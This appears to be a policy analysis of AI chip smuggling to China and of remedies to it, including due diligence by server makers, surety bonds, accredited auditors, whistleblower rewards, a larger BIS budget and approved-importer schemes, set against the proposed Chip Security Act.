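The indictment over Super Micro's servers gave the Chip Security Act new urgency, Bloomberg Government reported in March. Yet the public debate has been almost entirely about Nvidia. Lawmakers can question one dominant chip designer more easily than a dozen server makers. Scott's opening statement covers smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, but mentions no server maker (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

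Super Micro's and Lenovo's public statements about the smuggling cases do not show whether either company wants location checks, mandatory audits or no new law. Some server makers may belong to the technology associations that asked for more testing in a letter, but membership does not show that they agreed with it. Server makers may also have met lawmakers without disclosing it.

Server makers would have reasons to stay quiet. Super Micro is under investigation and would look bad if it opposed a bill against smuggling. Dell and HPE depend on Nvidia for scarce chips, so they may not want to contradict it in front of Congress.

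The SIA is an imperfect substitute because it is mainly concerned with chips. In March 2025, for example, it sent BIS detailed comments on the rule that requires foundries to check their customers (SIA, 2025). A server maker would have different questions, such as how much it must learn about a distributor's customers.

Nvidia's interests also differ from those of the companies that buy its chips, because audits could shift work from Nvidia to whoever sold the machines. A server maker that lets Nvidia negotiate on its behalf could end up with the more expensive option.

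The server makers will have another chance to state their views if the bill passes, because the March text requires Commerce to consult the public before it issues the reporting rule. Letters from Dell or Super Micro during that consultation would be much better evidence of what they want than a line in a lobbying report.

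## Stricter duties for server makers compared with other remedies

The Chip Security Act would require some check on the location of exported chips. It does not specify how much a seller must learn about the final user, or who loses money when a server disappears. Six other measures address these questions, and several would work much better together than alone.

| Remedy | Who pays first | What changes | How it could fail |
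|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence beyond the first buyer | Server makers and distributors | Sellers no longer benefit from not knowing the user | Buyers forge the answers |
| Surety bonds | Buyers | Buyers lose money if servers go missing, and insurers have a reason to investigate them | Nobody detects the diversion |
| Accredited auditors | Importers | Inspectors work for someone other than the seller | Auditors go easy on the companies that hire them |
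| Whistleblower rewards | Companies that BIS fines | Employees can gain by reporting | The violator has no money to collect |
| A larger BIS | Taxpayers | Smugglers and careless sellers are more likely to get caught | Congress provides less than BIS needs |
| Approved importers only | Applicants and BIS | Buyers must prove themselves before they can order | An approved buyer diverts, or smugglers buy inside the United States |

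### Due diligence beyond the first buyer

At present, a server maker that sells through a distributor can usually ignore the final user unless a red flag appears. A stricter duty would require it to learn the final user's name, owners and site before shipping more than a set quantity, and to get some of the evidence from someone other than the buyer. A distributor buying for stock would have to supply these details before passing the servers on. BIS could then penalise a company for failing to inquire, without proving what the company knew.

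BIS already requires foundries to check their customers, so there is a precedent for stricter duties on server makers. But that rule's status has been in some doubt. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS last summer to make clear that the rule was still in effect.

Server makers would pay for the extra staff and probably pass on part of the cost, but the duty would weaken companies' incentive to do only the minimum needed to avoid liability. Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that the law creates this incentive, and note that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of knowledge.

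The paper also shows how a buyer could get around the duty. In a case reported by The Information, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a shell company with its own website, and rented data-centre space to hold the machines in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the machines went to China. A server maker could have phoned the landlord, who would have truthfully confirmed the lease. Checks before the sale therefore need to be followed by at least one unannounced check some months after it.

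Distributors would also resist giving a server maker their customer lists, since the server maker might then sell to those customers directly. They could report to BIS instead. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could use its existing powers to require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled AI chips. That would let BIS add up what one customer had bought from different server makers. But foreign resellers might not comply. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

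### Surety bonds

A surety bond is a guarantee from a third company, usually an insurer, to pay if someone breaks a promise. US customs already uses bonds to make sure importers pay their duties. A buyer of AI servers could promise, backed by a bond, to keep them with the declared user and show them on request. If the servers went missing, the government would collect on the bond and the insurer would try to recover the money from the buyer.

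A front company may have no assets for the insurer to recover, so the insurer would investigate it, demand a cash deposit or refuse to issue the bond. The insurer would have a better incentive than the server maker to check the buyer, because it would earn a small fee if all went well and lose the whole bond if the buyer had lied.

To see how large the bond would have to be, suppose a server costs $500,000 in the United States and the buyer deposits the full bond in cash. Suppose also that a smuggler who gets caught has already been paid in China and loses only the bond. If *M* is the smuggler's margin per server, *p* the chance of detection and *B* the bond, then

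*expected profit = M − pB*

The smuggler breaks even when *B = M / p*. A larger bond makes smuggling unprofitable on average.

Because the margin is uncertain, the table uses a low value of $100,000 and a high value of $500,000. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024, but servers with Nvidia's B300 now reportedly sell in China for close to double the US list price. The two lower detection rates come from Epoch AI and are the bottom of its range and its central guess. The 95% rate is a target Grunewald has proposed for audits.

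| Chance of detection | Break-even bond, $100,000 margin | Break-even bond, $500,000 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $5 million |
| 25% | $400,000 | $2 million |
| 95% | About $105,000 | About $526,000 |

At the high margin and a 25% detection rate, the bond would have to be four times the price of the server, and few honest buyers could deposit that much. At a 95% detection rate, it would be roughly the price of the server. Bonds are therefore a poor substitute for inspections, though they would make inspections a stronger deterrent.

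The deposit would also cost honest buyers money. If borrowing costs 8% a year, a $400,000 deposit would cost $32,000 a year, or 6.4% of the server's price. An established company could probably get a guarantee without depositing the full amount. If an insurer expected one such buyer in a hundred to forfeit the bond, its expected loss would be $4,000 per server. A new cloud company with no track record would pay much more, even if it was honest.

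The example leaves out prison and the chance that agents seize the servers before the smuggler is paid, so a smaller bond might be enough. But a Chinese customer that badly needed the servers might cover the smuggler's losses. Even then, the bond would leave a trail. An 80% bond on Company-1's purchases would have come to $2 billion, and an insurer would have wanted to know where that money came from.

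### Accredited auditors

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods hire a private auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would make random visits, count the servers and examine a few closely, then report any sign of a violation. BIS would approve each auditor's plan in advance and could penalise a firm that did not carry it out. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and new specialist firms could compete for the work.

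The proposal estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The cost would be about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of what the chips cost to buy. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if inspectors may have to travel abroad. But even at $20,000 per inspection, the total would be $16.8 million a year, or 0.034% of the chips' price.

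The detection rate is harder to accept than the cost. It depends on auditors visiting large sites more often, so a smuggler who spread servers among many small sites would be less likely to be caught. It also depends on auditors recognising replicas.

BIS would need relatively few people. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could start the programme in two to five months and that six to fourteen could run it. BIS now makes about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls, while auditors would make 840 for every million AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald say that no system for accrediting these auditors exists yet.

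BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence requirement for buyers that accept an audit. The first option has become more useful since BIS widened its licence requirements in November. Neither option would cover a sale inside the United States, such as Lenovo's to Hao Global.

The main weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An importer could look for a lenient firm, much as a manager at Super Micro allegedly chose a "friendly" auditor for Company-1. BIS could prevent this by collecting a fee from importers and assigning the auditors itself. Private auditors do sometimes put their reputation ahead of a client, as Ernst & Young did when it resigned as Super Micro's auditor.

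### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report export violations. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill, anyone whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10% to 30% of the fine. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and the law would protect informants from retaliation by their employers.

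Violators' fines would pay for the rewards, so Congress would not have to provide new money, although the fund might take a year or two to build up. The model is a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme that has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

If BIS had fined Super Micro the maximum for the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in the spring of 2025, the fine would have been $1.02 billion, and an informant could have received between $102 million and $306 million. BIS would first have had to prove the company liable, but an employee who saw a manager getting compliance holds lifted would still have had a strong reason to report it. A smuggler told The Information that "strong personal relationships" with sales staff at companies like Dell and Super Micro had provided thousands of chips. If that is true, colleagues of those staff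 may well have noticed.

Rewards would be less effective against small foreign resellers, as IAPS acknowledges. The reward comes out of what BIS collects, and BIS may be unable to collect from a company with no US presence. An informant who exposed only a shell company like Hao Global, which had almost no assets, might receive nothing.

In the 2021 fiscal year, three quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers had tried their companies' internal reporting systems first, which may ease companies' concern that employees will bypass those systems. An informant might wait for a violation to grow, because a larger fine brings a larger reward, but the possibility that a colleague will report it first should limit such delays.

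BIS could also develop a bad incentive if it could spend the fines on its general work, so IAPS recommends limiting the fund to rewards and the programme's core functions. Grunewald and Fist would go further and let private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

### A larger BIS

Every remedy so far depends on BIS to write rules, follow up on reports or collect penalties. According to the GAO, funded positions at BIS rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. Grunewald notes that a single export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which include most of the countries on the known smuggling routes.

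| Fiscal year | Amount for BIS | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $191 million | Enacted |
| 2026 | $303 million | House committee bill |
| 2026 | $235 million | Enacted |
| 2027 | $450 million | Administration's request |
| 2027 | $414.2 million | Senate committee draft |

President Trump signed the 2026 increase into law on 23 January, according to the trade law firm Barnes Richardson. For 2027, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that BIS wants 1,077 positions in total. The new staff would include 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers. BIS also wants to station 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Torres Trade Law.

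Congress has been receptive to a larger BIS budget, but the final amount may be lower than a committee proposes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), a draft dated 12 November, would give BIS $414,189,000, which is 76% more than in 2026 but about $36 million less than the request. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that House appropriators had proposed $303 million for 2026, but BIS eventually got $68 million less.

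Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has said that investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle, according to another Torres Trade Law briefing. More agents would therefore raise the chance that a known lead becomes a case. Without more agents, a whistleblower programme might mainly add to the backlog, although an insider's tip should be quicker to investigate than a rumour.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is possible but far from certain. The requested increase is $215 million a year, while IAPS puts the median annual total of export penalties since 2011 at $29 million. The settlement with Applied Materials alone would cover the increase for a year, but BIS cannot count on one that size every year. Fines are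 also a poor measure of success because they don't reflect smuggling that is deterred by fear of arrest.

Money for agents does not help companies understand the rules. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticises BIS's plans for including nothing on licensing, outreach or guidance. This is overstated, since the engineers would help with licence decisions. But *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that BIS is engaging less with industry as it focuses more on enforcement. Honest companies could then make more mistakes while the penalties for those mistakes are rising.

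### Sales only to approved importers

Grunewald argues in a May 2026 article that allowing sales only to approved importers would essentially solve the smuggling problem. In many countries, a seller can now supply any buyer not covered by a restriction. Under an approval system, it could supply only companies BIS had already examined. BIS's pre-approval programme for data centres is a small version of such a system.

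The advantage is that an approved company would have something to lose. Grunewald and Fist note that anyone can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. If approval required a real data centre, known owners and regular inspections, a smuggler could not replace a lost front company so cheaply. The Thai companies named in the Zheng case would probably have failed to get approval, since the chip designer could not verify the supposed user.

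"Essentially solve" is still too strong, because OBON, the Thai company reported to be Company-1, and Megaspeed both had official connections that might have helped them win approval. Approved buyers would need continuing inspections, and the agency would have to be willing to remove a well-connected company. The system would also have to cover large sales inside the United States, or smugglers could buy there, as Hsu did.

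Legitimate foreign users are right to worry about being shut out. A university in Indonesia or a start-up in Kenya might wait months for BIS to consider an application, while Microsoft could open a data centre in either country under an approval it already held. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, about the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, one participant said that the rule's tiers of countries and buyers made things easier for the American hyperscalers.

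An exemption for small purchases would help. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a rebuilding.tech paper written before the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, proposed cutting the amount a company in a less trusted country could import each year without a licence from 1,700 H100-equivalents to 200, which is still enough for 25 ordinary H100 servers. To buy the 141,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to the Super Micro case in a single year, smugglers would have needed 83 front companies with a cap of 1,700 and 705 with a cap of 200. The exemption would work only if BIS counted companies with the same owner as one buyer.

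According to Fudan University, BIS was developing a similar system, in which licensing would depend on how much computing power a buyer wanted, but withdrew the proposal in March 2026 before formally issuing it.

### Would smuggling simply move?

Stricter duties on the large server makers would push some buyers toward small resellers, loose chips and foreign companies. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the response to such barriers is "always more creative routing, not less trade". There is some evidence of this. Grunewald and Fist found Chinese retailers advertising servers from Chinese makers such as Inspur that contained banned Nvidia chips. Smugglers had presumably brought in cards or modules for assembly in China, which a duty on sellers of finished servers would not have prevented.

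Stricter duties for server makers would probably reduce total smuggling, because some of it would move to smaller channels but probably not all. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth an average of $268,000, about the price of one H100 server. A smuggler would need more than 9,000 shipments of that size to replace Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases. Each would require a seller, a carrier and a cover story for customs, and any of them could attract attention.

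US rules also cover Nvidia chips in foreign-made servers, so buyers who want to avoid those rules would need foreign chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers uneasy about US oversight may turn to chipmakers in Europe and Israel that can present themselves as neutral. For now, those companies would have trouble coming close to Nvidia's volume. The risk that buyers will switch grows if competitors improve, and it is greater for measures applied to the chip itself than for asking who owns the data centre.

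Renting is probably the easiest substitute for buying servers. In early 2026, Tang and Tran described cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Stricter duties on server makers would therefore achieve much less if BIS did not also enforce its November rule on large rentals.

### Costs and private power

Fixed costs weigh more on small sellers. A compliance department that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that sells $10 billion of servers and 4% of the revenue of one that sells $50 million. Small system integrators could lose business to Dell for reasons unrelated to smuggling. A threshold based on order size would spare many of them, and BIS could run a shared service for checking owners and addresses. But smugglers are likely to turn to small resellers next, so a complete exemption would defeat the duties' purpose of preventing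 smuggling.

Stricter duties would also give companies more say over who can get computing power. A server maker that fears a penalty can refuse a customer without giving a reason. A customer refused by one maker can go to another, but a shared blacklist or a refusal by Nvidia could shut the customer out of the market. Under a bond system, insurers would have similar power and might treat a whole country as too risky.

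The best answer is to leave the final decision with BIS. A company could delay a sale while it investigated, but a customer it refused could ask BIS for a ruling based on published criteria. Governments can be unfair too, and an approval system could become a bargaining tool in trade talks. But a customer can at least challenge a public decision with stated reasons, which is more than Nvidia's private list offers.

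### Are controls on chip manufacturing more important?

China can also get computing power by making its own chips. IAPS reports that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC, enough for over a million of its Ascend 910C processors. Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is about 466,000 chips. The smuggled Nvidia chips are more powerful, but a single failure at one foundry supplied hardware on a similar scale to all the smuggling. Chip-making equipment could matter even more, because a factory keeps producing chips for years.

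This is a good reason to assign BIS's scarcest experts to foundries and equipment first, but a weaker reason to exempt server makers from stricter duties, since they would pay for most of their own checks. The two policies also reinforce each other, because smuggled chips are most valuable when China cannot make good substitutes. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip had two to three times the performance of China's best chip.

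### Regulating Nvidia instead

A simpler alternative to stricter duties for server makers is for Nvidia to strengthen its own checks and make its distribution network do the same. Grunewald and Fist argue that this would cover most smuggling cases. They estimate that Nvidia has between 80% and 95% of the AI chip market, and all the evidence of AI chip smuggling they had found by June 2025 involved its products. Nvidia also supplies nearly every server maker, and it could refuse to supply any partner that did not cooperate.

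A rule for Nvidia would avoid several problems with a rule for server makers. BIS could concentrate on one very large company and would not have to define "server maker". Dell could not win customers by being less strict than Super Micro, because both would buy Nvidia's chips on the same terms. Those terms would bind Taiwanese server makers by contract, even where a US agency would struggle to get their records. Nvidia also controls the firmware and keys needed to check a chip's location.

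Nvidia is also sometimes close enough to the buyer to judge it. Grunewald and Fist report that large orders often involve three-way negotiations between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia. Nvidia now visits data centres itself and keeps a list of approved buyers in Asia. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues more generally that the United States should move enforcement "from the airport gate to the factory floor".

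If Congress could add only one new duty, it would probably do better to place it on Nvidia than on server makers. BIS could require the company to keep a register of who receives its chips, set minimum checks for its partners and have outside auditors review its work. AMD and other chip designers would need the same rule, or smugglers would have a reason to switch to their chips.

But a server maker may know facts about a buyer that Nvidia does not. If the law made only Nvidia responsible, a server maker that hid such facts would risk losing its supply of chips only if Nvidia found out and was willing to punish a partner that buys billions of dollars of its products. If the Taiwanese charges are true, Nvidia's own staff can also be part of the problem.

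A narrow duty on server makers would cover this gap at a modest cost. It would require them to pass on what they know about the user, record which chips went into which server, and bar sales staff from lifting compliance holds. Nvidia could demand all three in its contracts, but if the law required them, BIS could fine a server maker for a violation even if Nvidia preferred to keep selling to it.
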